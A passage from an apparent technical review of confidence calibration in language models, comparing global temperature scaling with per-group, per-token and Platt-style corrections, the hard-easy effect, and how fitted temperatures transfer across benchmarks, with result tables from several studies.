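| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The results vary a lot, even for one model. Some pairs had nearly uniform overconfidence, while others had opposite biases that partly cancelled. The excess was below 0.01 in 13 of the 48 pairs and at least 0.06 in 18. Changing the cutoff from 0.05 to values between 0.01 and 0.15 gave 14 to 20 such pairs. The paper states that the worst region in those 18 pairs held 41% of test examples on average, but its pair-by-pair figures range from under 1% to 48% and average about 26%, which is still too large to dismiss as a few odd questions.

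A method that searches for bad regions will tend to find some by chance. To test for this, the researchers took six pairs with moderate or high variation, shuffled the training and validation labels 20 times and repeated the whole search each time. In every pair, the excess was larger with the real labels than with shuffled ones, for example 0.124 against 0.025 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF it was 0.135 against 0.063, so the excess was above the 0.06 threshold even with shuffled labels. Repeating the search with different random seeds gave similar maps, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 between runs.

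This is good evidence that calibration error varies within a dataset, but weaker evidence that the right temperature varies. A model that needs T = 2 on every input is overconfident by 15 points where its confidence is 0.90 and by only 5 where it is 0.60, although one temperature corrects both. In HH-RLHF, which supplies seven of the 18 pairs, confidence is the probability that the human preferred the first response. The confidence of a model that needs T = 2 would therefore be too high at 0.90 and too low at 0.10, which looks like two opposite biases but is a single temperature error. The exam results don't have this second problem, because confidence there always refers to the model's own top answer. A direct test would apply one temperature and measure the error that remains in each region.

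The design is also limited to base models, whose confidences spread over a wider range than those of the tuned models most people use, and to answers that are simply right or wrong. The method generates the regions, and nobody has described what the questions in each one have in common. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, each region contained a mixture of subjects, so sorting the questions by subject would not have recovered the regions. Finding them required about 12,000 to 193,000 labelled examples per dataset and access to the model's internal states.

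### Difficulty

One property that does have a plain description is difficulty. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for it in eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, in a study whose plan they registered beforehand. Over all their question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The signed gap depended heavily on the questions. The table gives it in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets:

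| Model | Logic puzzles (LSAT) | True/false trivia (BoolQ) | Science trivia (SciQ) | Reading (SAT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +55 (34%) | +17 (69%) | +3 (91%) | +2 (84%) |
| GPT-4o | +50 (36%) | +8 (85%) | −5 (97%) | −14 (93%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +26 (45%) | +8 (84%) | −5 (97%) | −16 (99%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1 (97%) | +14 (85%) | −2 (98%) | −6 (99%) |
| GPT-o3 | −15 (97%) | −3 (86%) | −15 (98%) | −22 (98%) |

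Large overconfidence appears where accuracy is low. The logic puzzles were very hard for most models but easy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose gap on them was close to zero. Exceptions include GPT-o3, which was underconfident on all four sets, and Llama-3.1-8B, which was underconfident on none. Only 86 logic puzzles remained after data cleaning, so the figures for them are rough. The four sets also differ in subject, format and length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

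Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model guesses an American's age at death from their sex and an age the person has reached, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability for any guess. A narrower margin makes the question harder without changing anything else about it, and the added difficulty is visible to the model in the question.

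As the margin narrowed, the models' confidence fell less than the true probability did. At a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points on the easiest questions. At 1 year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points on the hardest questions.

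For each model, the researchers also calculated the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. If a model's guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means that its confidence fully tracks difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that its confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, with confidence averaging about 80%, and GPT-4o had a slope of 0.604. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.168, and the other six averaged 0.732.

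A model can look calibrated on average even when its overconfidence varies substantially between questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated an average confidence of 53.1%, against a true average of 54.5%, a gap of about one point. But with its slope of 0.180, its overconfidence should differ by about 14 points between a question where its best guess has a 90% chance of being correct and one where it has a 10% chance.

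Some models had probably memorised the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged the written reasoning, found strong evidence of this in 22% of all answers and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained in the answers without such evidence, but DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 each gave only 35 to 45 of these, too few to establish how they behave without the tables. The comparison between Claude models is more reliable because almost none of their answers showed strong evidence of memorisation. The reasoning models in that comparison also had much lower slopes (0.180 and 0.327) than Haiku 3 (0.996).

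*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader but less controlled comparison, covering twelve models and 38 tasks in eight areas such as coding, mathematics and science. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10 after each task. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and the hard ones from recent tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. The signed gap averaged 0.20 on the standard tasks and 0.42 on the hard ones, and it was larger on the hard tasks for every model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gap rose from −0.025 to +0.196, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from +0.252 to +0.492.

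The direction is consistent, but the sizes are less certain. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities, although no model had been asked for a probability. They also marked the Humanity's Last Exam answers by exact text match, a stricter rule than the exam's own, which can count a right answer as wrong because of its wording. Such errors lower measured accuracy on the hard tasks and make the models look more overconfident there. Unlike LifeEval, this comparison also can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter, because the two sets contain different tasks.

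### Why the right temperature changes with difficulty

Whenever confidence moves less than accuracy, the required correction depends on difficulty. Suppose a model's mean confidence changes by half a point for each point of accuracy, and is exactly right on questions of medium difficulty:

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap | T needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.875 | −0.075 | 0.66 |
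| Medium | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hard | 0.65 | 0.725 | +0.075 | 1.57 |

Fitting T on the easy questions sharpens the model's confidence, which worsens its overconfidence on the hard ones. This is the two-group problem again, but here the groups also differ in confidence, which makes the miscalibration easier to correct. If every answer had exactly the confidence in its row, a slope and an intercept would correct all three rows to within about two points, because lower confidence would identify the harder questions.

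Real models differ in how well their confidence identifies the harder questions. In LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models but only 0.48 for the others. For the others, answers with the same confidence can have very different chances of being right, as in the two-group example, so a slope and an intercept would help less. Other work points to the same weakness. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking an economics exam recognised the hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely followed their success rate. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the worst failures came where accuracy was low and token probabilities were spread out but stated confidence stayed high.

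### Is the effect only regression to the mean?

Critics of the hard-easy effect in people have argued that it is a statistical artefact, and Michael and colleagues call this the most parsimonious explanation. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through a noisy judgment of how hard the question is. Confidence therefore falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. This pattern would appear even if people and models had no particular tendency to overstate their confidence on hard questions.

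The way researchers choose the hard questions can exaggerate it further. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions at a confidence of 0.80 and gets 20 wrong. If a researcher labels those 20 "hard" and the rest "easy", the model appears overconfident by 80 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones. Both gaps appear only because the labels sorted the questions by luck. Smaller gaps can occur whenever researchers use the same answers to determine both difficulty and accuracy.

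LifeEval rules out this second problem. The life tables and the margin fix the difficulty before the model answers, and the score is a true probability rather than one person's age at death, so luck in the outcomes doesn't affect it. LifeEval doesn't rule out the first problem, because the same slope could come from a model that misjudges how much a narrow margin matters or from one that judges it correctly but reports a noisy number pulled towards the middle of the scale. Rounding may add some of that noise, since 91% of the confidences from the non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%.

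The cause makes little difference for a fixed temperature. If we treat the LifeEval averages as single forecasts, the 20-year questions need T = 0.58 and the 1-year questions need T = 0.29. Both temperatures sharpen the forecasts, even though the models are overconfident at 1 year, because sharpening lowers any probability that is already below 50%. The 20-year temperature would reduce the 1-year confidence from 34% to only 24%, when the true probability is under 10%.

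## Comparisons of one global parameter with finer corrections

If different kinds of input need different temperatures, fitting a separate temperature for each kind can help. But each one needs its own labels, and a temperature fitted on too few labels can be further from the right value than a global one. Several studies have compared the two approaches directly, with conflicting results.

### One temperature per question type

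In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri of Intel tried both on Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options, such as the categories for a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. Laya divides its logits by a stored temperature before it reports anything, so they fitted a multiplier on top of that temperature. They ran 1,065 questions of four types:

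| Question type | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Multiplier needed | Total temperature needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 12 options | 270 | 0.722 | 0.947 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Rating scale | 89 | 0.584 | 0.667 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.960 | 0.843 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

Before any correction, the pooled ECE was 0.073. The average of the four types' own ECEs was about twice that, at 0.143, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel when the types are pooled. The single multiplier for all questions was 2.43, and it raised the pooled ECE to 0.173 and the average to 0.210. It was too weak for the 12-option questions, and it lowered confidence in the largest group, where confidence needed to be raised. For example, it lowers a top confidence of 0.63 on a three-option question to 0.45 if the other two options are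 equally likely, although accuracy in that group is 0.69.

A fit on all the data could raise the pooled error because it minimises log loss, which depends heavily on confident mistakes. The median confidence on the 12-option questions was 0.999. Lowering the confidence in those answers improved the log loss of the model's confidence in its top answers from 0.694 to 0.660 but worsened the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.219.

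Khan and Misri then fitted a separate multiplier for each type, using five-fold cross-validation. This lowered the average ECE to 0.073, the pooled ECE to 0.039 and the Brier score to 0.169.

The separate fit clearly performs better here, but Laya's own settings exaggerate its advantage. The stored temperature for 12-option questions was 0.10, which the software raises to its minimum of 0.5, so Laya was sharpening the answers that most needed softening. Relative to the raw logits, the temperatures needed range only from 0.94 to 2.10, much less than the multipliers do. The 2.10 is also uncertain because the logged probabilities were rounded to four decimals, leaving many exact zeros that Khan and Misri had to replace with a small number before fitting. Other reasonable replacements lower the 12-option multiplier from 4.20 to as little as 2.25, for a total temperature of about 1.1. A single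 temperature on the raw logits might therefore have done much less harm, but Khan and Misri couldn't test this because they had only the published probabilities. Of the 33 versions of the model they examined, 30 needed a 12-option multiplier between 0.8 and 1.25.

The separate temperatures needed few labels. Ten per type brought the average ECE to 0.089, and 320 per type lowered it only to 0.078. Platt scaling needed 20 labels per type to get below 0.093, or 65% of the original error. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin, needed 40, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, needed 80. With 40 or more labels per type, Platt scaling had a lower error than temperature scaling, and with 320 its error was 0.046. The flexible methods also had much lower errors on the questions they were fitted to than on new ones. Isotonic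 regression had an average ECE of zero on the fitted questions and 0.108 on new ones, while temperature scaling had 0.074 and 0.073.

Dividing the questions by type still left large differences within a type. Among questions with 3 to 5 options, the model was underconfident by 22 points in Japanese and overconfident by 15 in Arabic, so no single temperature could correct both. The questions came from seven evaluation sets, and when Khan and Misri fitted the multipliers on six sets and tested them on the seventh, the average ECE fell only to 0.099. On the multilingual set, it rose from 0.058 to 0.092. Separate temperatures improved 31 of the 33 model versions when the test questions were a random sample, but only 21 when they came from a new set.

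The same language model wrote all the questions and labels, including those in the held-out sets, so real traffic could be harder still. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that model. A second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels, depending on the set, and removing the disputed questions hardly changed the results.

For some uses, knowing the question type matters more than correcting the confidence. Suppose a developer wants Laya to answer only when it is confident enough to keep errors near 10%. Laya could answer 6.9% of the questions with one threshold on the original confidences, and 46.3% with one threshold after the per-type correction. With a separate threshold for each type and no correction, it could answer 45.4%.

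### One temperature across four subject areas

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, tested a global temperature on a far larger scale. They trained six models to choose between options in Chinese, in sizes from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. Three of the models only make decisions, while the three "unified" ones also pick out names and other items in a text. For each they fitted one temperature on a validation set, which for the decision-only models held 1,993 decisions, and tested it on about 300,000 others. Roughly two-thirds of the test decisions were medical and one-third general, with legal and financial ones making up less than 3%. The table gives ECE in percent before and after the correction:

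| Model | T | Medical | Financial | General | Legal | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-only 0.8B | 1.11 | 0.17 → 1.13 | 1.50 → 3.06 | 3.03 → 1.69 | 5.70 → 4.03 | 1.07 → 0.28 |
| Decision-only 2B | 1.07 | 0.73 → 0.24 | 1.98 → 1.86 | 3.01 → 1.93 | 3.78 → 3.28 | 1.49 → 0.64 |
| Decision-only 4B | 1.02 | 0.35 → 0.21 | 1.40 → 1.77 | 3.25 → 2.89 | 1.65 → 1.33 | 1.26 → 0.98 |
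| Unified 0.8B | 1.13 | 0.36 → 1.02 | 1.13 → 2.37 | 2.84 → 1.02 | 2.32 → 2.29 | 1.12 → 0.43 |
| Unified 2B | 1.06 | 0.25 → 0.49 | 2.24 → 1.76 | 2.46 → 1.67 | 3.29 → 2.58 | 0.92 → 0.26 |
| Unified 4B | 1.10 | 0.16 → 0.90 | 1.51 → 1.44 | 2.84 → 1.56 | 2.45 → 1.69 | 0.97 → 0.14 |

The pooled error fell in all six models, as did the general and legal errors, but the medical error rose in four models and the financial error in three. The smallest decision-only model shows why. Before the correction, it was overconfident by 3.0 points on general decisions and right on average on medical ones. Softening its confidence on all decisions cut the general overconfidence to 1.4 points but left the model underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions and 2.0 on financial ones. These errors have opposite signs, so they cancel in the pooled ECE of 0.28%. The average of the four subjects' ECEs, weighted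 by their share of the decisions, rose from about 1.2% to 1.4%, so by that measure the correction made the model slightly worse.

The harm is small, however. Log loss improved in every model, and most of the errors that grew are still below 2.5%. These models had trained on 13 million decisions of the same kind and were close to calibrated before any correction, so a temperature could not help or hurt them much. Yan and Guo recommend a separate temperature for each subject when the subject of an incoming question is known.

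### A temperature for every token

Some researchers have gone further and let the temperature vary with each input, or with each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model writes. Xie, Chen and colleagues proposed this for chat models in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024). Earlier work had found that training on human preferences makes language models less calibrated. Xie and colleagues argued that the loss of calibration varies with the input, so a single temperature cannot correct it.

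Their method adds a small network that reads the language model's internal state at each position and outputs a temperature for the next token. All the logits at one position share a temperature, so the most likely token stays the same. They trained this network on general instructions and answers, unrelated to the tests, and compared it with one temperature fitted on the same data. The table gives ECE with the single temperature and then with the adaptive one:

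| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | TriviaQA (trivia) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.270 → 0.125 | 0.187 → 0.069 | 0.492 → 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | 0.093 → 0.050 | 0.269 → 0.254 | 0.313 → 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 0.175 → 0.092 | 0.065 → 0.061 | 0.443 → 0.192 |

The adaptive method had the lower ECE every time, often by a wide margin, but the two methods were also trained with different losses. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature with ordinary log loss, and the adaptive one with a loss that trains the model towards an even spread over all tokens wherever its top choice is wrong. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, ECE was 0.270 with the single temperature and 0.125 with the adaptive method. When they trained the adaptive network with ordinary log loss instead, its ECE was 0.226. Varying the temperature therefore accounts for 0.044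 of the improvement, and the new loss for 0.101. A single temperature fitted with the new loss might have closed much of the gap.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison and got the opposite result. The researchers tried both losses with every method and kept the settings that did best on validation data. They tested three newer chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD. The models answer from memory on the first two, and read a passage containing the answer on SQuAD.

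Their confidence refers to the meaning of an answer. The model answers each question ten times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris". In the simplest of the seven confidence measures they tried, confidence is the share of the ten answers in the largest group. The competitors to the single temperature were the adaptive method and a form of Platt scaling with its own slope and intercept for every token in the vocabulary. The table gives the calibration error for the simplest measure, using a version of ECE whose bins all hold the same number of answers:

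| Test and model | Fitted T | One temperature | Platt scaling per token | Adaptive temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 1.26 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 1.80 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 1.18 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 2.00 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 2.41 | 0.155 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
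| Natural Questions, Mistral | 1.70 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| SQuAD, Llama | 1.38 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | 1.75 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 1.09 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.112 |

On the two tests that models answered from memory, the single temperature beat the adaptive one by 0.035 to 0.160. It also better separated right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the spread of the ten answers over different meanings was larger for a wrong answer than for a right one 85% of the time with the single temperature and 84% with the adaptive one. On SQuAD, the figures were 78% and 58%.

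The single temperature did not always perform best. On TriviaQA with Llama, one of the other confidence measures had an error of 0.104 with a single temperature and 0.078 with Platt scaling. On SQuAD, where the models were right about 95% of the time and already close to calibrated, the fitted temperature gave a larger calibration error than a fixed temperature of 0.5 or 1. Llama's Brier score there was also worse with the fitted temperature.

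Lamb and colleagues suggest that the adaptive method did so badly because its network, which has millions of parameters, learned the wrong thing. Its loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens are punctuation and common words that carry little information about whether the answer is right. The network can lower its loss by adjusting the temperature for those tokens alone. Consistent with this, it often reached almost zero training loss, while the single temperature had a higher training loss but better-calibrated answers. A shortage of labels doesn't explain the result, because each dataset supplied about 60,000 calibration examples. The comparison with Platt scaling is less reliable, because the team trained Platt scaling with a learning rate ten times lower than the one for the single temperature, which may partly explain its weaker results.

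Their single temperature is the same for every token, but they fitted a new one for each dataset and model. For Llama, the fitted temperature was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, although both consist of short factual questions. The experiment is therefore evidence against correcting every token separately, but it also suggests that different tasks need different temperatures. Lamb and colleagues argue that fitting a temperature for each task should be standard practice. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise holds that each dataset needs its own temperature, and proposes learning a more flexible correction during training. In the experiment, the fitted temperature can also change which answer the model gives, because the model samples its ten answers at that temperature.

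Another test of input-dependent temperatures supports the idea that the loss matters more than the flexibility. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) studied questions on which human annotators disagree. It predicted a temperature for each input from four features of the logits, including the highest probability and its lead over the second. These temperatures did no better than one global temperature in any of eight settings, and in one they raised ECE from 11.63% to 13.09%. A temperature that depends on the logits can track the model's uncertainty, but it can't recover annotator disagreement that is missing from the labels. Fitting a single temperature to softened labels, which put less than full weight on the majority's answer, lowered ECE by 9% to 77%.

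Results on image classifiers are more favourable to input-dependent temperatures. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) compared methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. Its own method, which adapts the temperature to the input, had a lower calibration error than a single temperature in all 15, and an older adaptive method did in 14. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, the error was 5.90% with one temperature, 3.43% with the older adaptive method and 2.86% with the new one. Isotonic regression, which uses only the model's confidence, reached 3.08%. Most of the gain in that case therefore came from correcting high and low confidences by different amounts, which is possible even if inputs with the same confidence all get the same correction.

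### Extra parameters with and without penalties

Studies that propose a method tend to show it at its best, so broad comparisons of many methods are stronger evidence. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods on nearly 2,000 pairs of model and dataset. Most of the data were tables and the rest were images, and no language models were included. The study judged each method by how much it improved the Brier score on test data, because a method can get a low ECE by removing the differences in confidence between good and bad answers.

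With K classes, matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an intercept for each class, which takes K(K+1) parameters. For 100 classes that is 10,100 parameters, compared with one for temperature scaling. Plain matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling because it overfitted, much as it had for Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-100. Adding a general penalty on large parameters did little better. Structured matrix scaling has the same number of parameters, but it ranked first on average over the tests with more than two classes. Its penalties depend on the number of classes and calibration examples, so it departs far from a simple correction only when there are enough data to justify it. On the image datasets, it beat about 95% of competing methods on average.

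The benefit also depended on how much there was to correct. In 832 tests of older two-class models, the best methods beat around 60% of their competitors, while making no correction beat around 50%. Several methods made the predictions worse. On images, making no correction was one of the worst options.

Berta and colleagues tested methods that use only the model's probabilities. They found that a more flexible correction can beat a single temperature if it is fitted with suitable penalties, but their results don't show whether separate corrections for topics or question types would help. They fitted and tested each method on data from the same source, so they didn't test how a flexible correction performs when the mix of inputs changes.

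### How many labels a separate temperature needs

All these experiments involve a trade-off between bias and variance. A global temperature is biased for any group with a different best value, and more data won't remove that bias. A temperature fitted on one group avoids the bias but varies with the choice of calibration questions. In Khan and Misri's data, the multiplier for the 270 questions with 12 options varied by 3% between fitting samples, while the multiplier for the 25 yes-or-no questions varied by 29%.

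The formulas for the inverse temperature β = 1/T give a rough estimate of where the balance lies. Suppose a group has a best value β_g, an average curvature v_g and n_g labels. Using the global value β* in this group raises the log loss per answer by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v_g\,(\beta^{*}-\beta_g)^2$$

A value fitted on the group's own labels has a variance of about 1/(n_g v_g), which raises the log loss by 1/(2n_g) on average. If the pooled calibration set is large enough to ignore the error in β* itself, the separate fit is better when

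$$n_g > \frac{1}{v_g\,(\beta^{*}-\beta_g)^2}$$

When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the separate fit is worthwhile if the signed gap that the global temperature leaves in the group is larger than the standard error of the group's measured accuracy.

In the earlier example, groups A and B needed temperatures of 1 and 5.42 but shared a T of 2. About nine labels per group would be enough to make separate temperatures likely to do better than the shared one. This is consistent with Laya, where the types needed very different multipliers and ten labels each already helped. But suppose a group with a raw confidence of 0.90 needs T = 1.1 and the global value is 1. The two temperatures then give confidences only 2 points apart, and a separate temperature needs about 240 labels before it is likely to do better.

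The same rule suggests that Yan and Guo's smallest model would need up to about 800 labels to improve on the global temperature for medical decisions, and about 500 for financial ones. The true numbers could be lower, because a group whose confidences vary widely gives more information about its temperature. Their 1,993 calibration decisions would give about 500 per subject if divided evenly, so fitting separate temperatures on that set might have brought little benefit. Finding groups that aren't known in advance also takes labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used at least 12,000 per dataset to search for hidden regions.

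An engineer doesn't have to choose one extreme or the other. A standard statistical compromise, called shrinkage, takes a weighted average of the group's own estimate and the global value:

$$\tilde\beta_g = w_g\,\hat\beta_g + (1-w_g)\,\beta^{*}, \qquad w_g = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/(n_g v_g)}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the best values across groups. With s = 0.3 and a curvature of 0.5, a group's own estimate gets a weight of 0.31 if the group has ten labels and 0.90 if it has 200. The penalties in structured matrix scaling work similarly. If the groups all need nearly the same correction, s is close to zero and the weight stays small however many labels there are. The weight is also small when a group has very few labels, even if its best temperature is quite different. In either case, the single global parameter is the better choice.

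## Transfer tests on new questions and new tasks

Most studies described so far fitted and tested their corrections on questions from the same source. A transfer test keeps the model unchanged, fits the correction on one set of questions and applies it to another. The result can be compared with using no correction and with using one fitted on the new questions. A transferred temperature can improve calibration over no correction even when it is far from the best temperature for the new questions.

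In 2019, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues published the first large test of calibration under shifted data, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They fitted temperatures for image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on new clean photographs and on photographs with blur, noise and other distortions. Calibration was good on the clean photographs but got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks stayed better calibrated under distortion. Recent tests on language models change the subject or the type of question instead.

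### Eleven small models on two benchmarks

Shen, who proved the floor of one half for temperature scaling, also measured how fitted temperatures differ between tasks. Eleven open-weight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence as a whole number out of 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. For each model and benchmark, Shen picked the temperature with the lowest ECE on 200 calibration questions, then tested it on the remaining 1,271 (ARC) or 617 (TruthfulQA). Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the correct one always came first in this version. Without shuffling, a model that favours the first letter would have looked accurate, and its fitted temperature would have been too low.

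The table gives results for three of the models:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Best T | ECE, uncorrected | ECE with T | ECE with Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.97 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 8.94 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| Gemma3-4B, ARC | 72.6% | 3.24 | 0.224 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| Gemma3-4B, TruthfulQA | 41.2% | 57.8 | 0.541 | 0.104 | 0.091 |
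| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 100 (limit) | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Gemma3-1B, TruthfulQA | 23.7% | 100 (limit) | 0.675 | 0.278 | 0.088 |

A temperature of 8.94 lowers a stated confidence of 95% to 58%, while a temperature of 0.97 leaves it at 95%. Using Qwen2.5-7B's ARC temperature on TruthfulQA would leave nearly all of its overconfidence. Using its TruthfulQA temperature on ARC would lower its confidence to 58% on science questions that it usually gets right. Differences between very large temperatures have less effect than their size suggests. Raising the temperature from 8.94 to 57.8 lowers the same 95% only from 58% to 51%.

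The temperatures differ so much because accuracy changed between benchmarks but stated confidence hardly changed. The median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both benchmarks.

In eight of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the fitted temperature reached the maximum allowed, 100. The models in these combinations were right less than half the time, so temperature scaling could not reduce ECE below 0.5 minus accuracy. The ECE after scaling was within one percentage point of this limit in five combinations and 1.5 to 3 points above it in the other three. Platt scaling had a smaller calibration error in seven of the eight.

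For the other 14 combinations, Shen compared temperatures fitted at different levels of detail. The first and last rows below are averages of Shen's individual results for the same 14:

| Correction | Mean ECE |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.224 |
| One temperature for all models and both benchmarks | 0.157 |
| One temperature per benchmark | 0.155 |
| One temperature per model and benchmark | 0.072 |
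| Platt scaling per model and benchmark | 0.051 |

Even the crudest temperature removed 30% of the error. Fitting one per benchmark added almost nothing, because different models needed very different temperatures on the same questions. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that reduction comes from knowing the model alone. The error fell from 0.155 to 0.072 when each model had its own temperature on each benchmark, and Shen did not report results for one temperature per model. For Qwen2.5-7B, that single temperature would have had to cover both a task that needs 0.97 and one that needs 8.94.

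Fitting a separate temperature for each model introduces noise. For Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033 with the model's own temperature. With 200 questions and 92% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2 points, as large as the calibration error the fit was meant to remove.

Many systems use confidence only to decide which questions to pass to a person. Shen tested whether a threshold for that decision carries over. For five models, the threshold was the lowest one that kept the error rate on answered ARC questions within 20%. The table shows what happened when Shen used it on TruthfulQA, first with the stated confidences and then after fitting a temperature for each benchmark:

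| Model | Error rate, uncorrected | Share answered | Error rate with temperatures | Share answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.3% | 99.8% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.6% | 95.9% | 49.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 50.6% | 14.4% | – | 0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 32.6% | 99.4% | 20.9% | 34.8% |

All five models exceeded the 20% limit before correction. Applying the temperatures brought Gemma3-12B close to the limit, but it then answered only about a third of the questions. Rescaling couldn't fix the problem for Llama3.1-8B because it doesn't change the order of the stated confidences, and on TruthfulQA the model's confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones only 52% of the time.

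Shen also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate under 20% with at least 95% probability. Only three of the 22 combinations had one, and none did at a limit of 10%. The guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same source as the calibration set, so it doesn't cover transfer to another benchmark.

Shen reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA. Accuracy changed by at most 4 points, median confidence stayed between 90% and 95%, and the fitted temperature for the smallest model again reached the limit. The overconfidence is therefore not specific to one wording. But Shen doesn't report how a temperature fitted under the old wording performed under the new one, so this is weaker evidence about whether one temperature stays valid across wordings.

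### When a borrowed temperature does harm

The parabola approximation for log loss gives a rough rule for when borrowing pays. Let β_s be the inverse temperature fitted on the source questions and β_t the best value for the target questions. The borrowed value beats no correction (β = 1) when

$$|\beta_s - \beta_t| < |1 - \beta_t|$$

A temperature carried over to a new task helps only if its reciprocal is closer than 1 is to the reciprocal of the temperature the task needs. By this rule, a temperature of 6 helps on any task that needs more than about 1.7, which leaves a wide margin for error. A temperature of 1.26 helps only if the new task needs more than about 1.12.

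The rule also implies that transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Lamb and colleagues fitted temperatures for Llama of 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions. Using 1.26 on Natural Questions should capture about two-thirds of the possible improvement in log loss, while using 2.00 on TriviaQA should be slightly worse than not rescaling at all. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, also observed asymmetry when they fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on one set of maths problems and tested them on another. Both methods substantially reduced ECE on the problems they were fitted to, but a correction that worked from one set to a second often did not work from the second to the first.

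Mild corrections are the risky ones, as their failure on a Turkish model shows. *ufakzeka-karar* (Teke, 2026) describes the model, which has 182 million parameters and chooses between listed options, for example to route a customer's message. Teke held four customer-support questions out of the first version's training data, then fitted a temperature for each question type on validation data from many tasks. The temperatures were 1.23 for choices, 1.40 for yes-or-no questions and 1.05 for rating scales.

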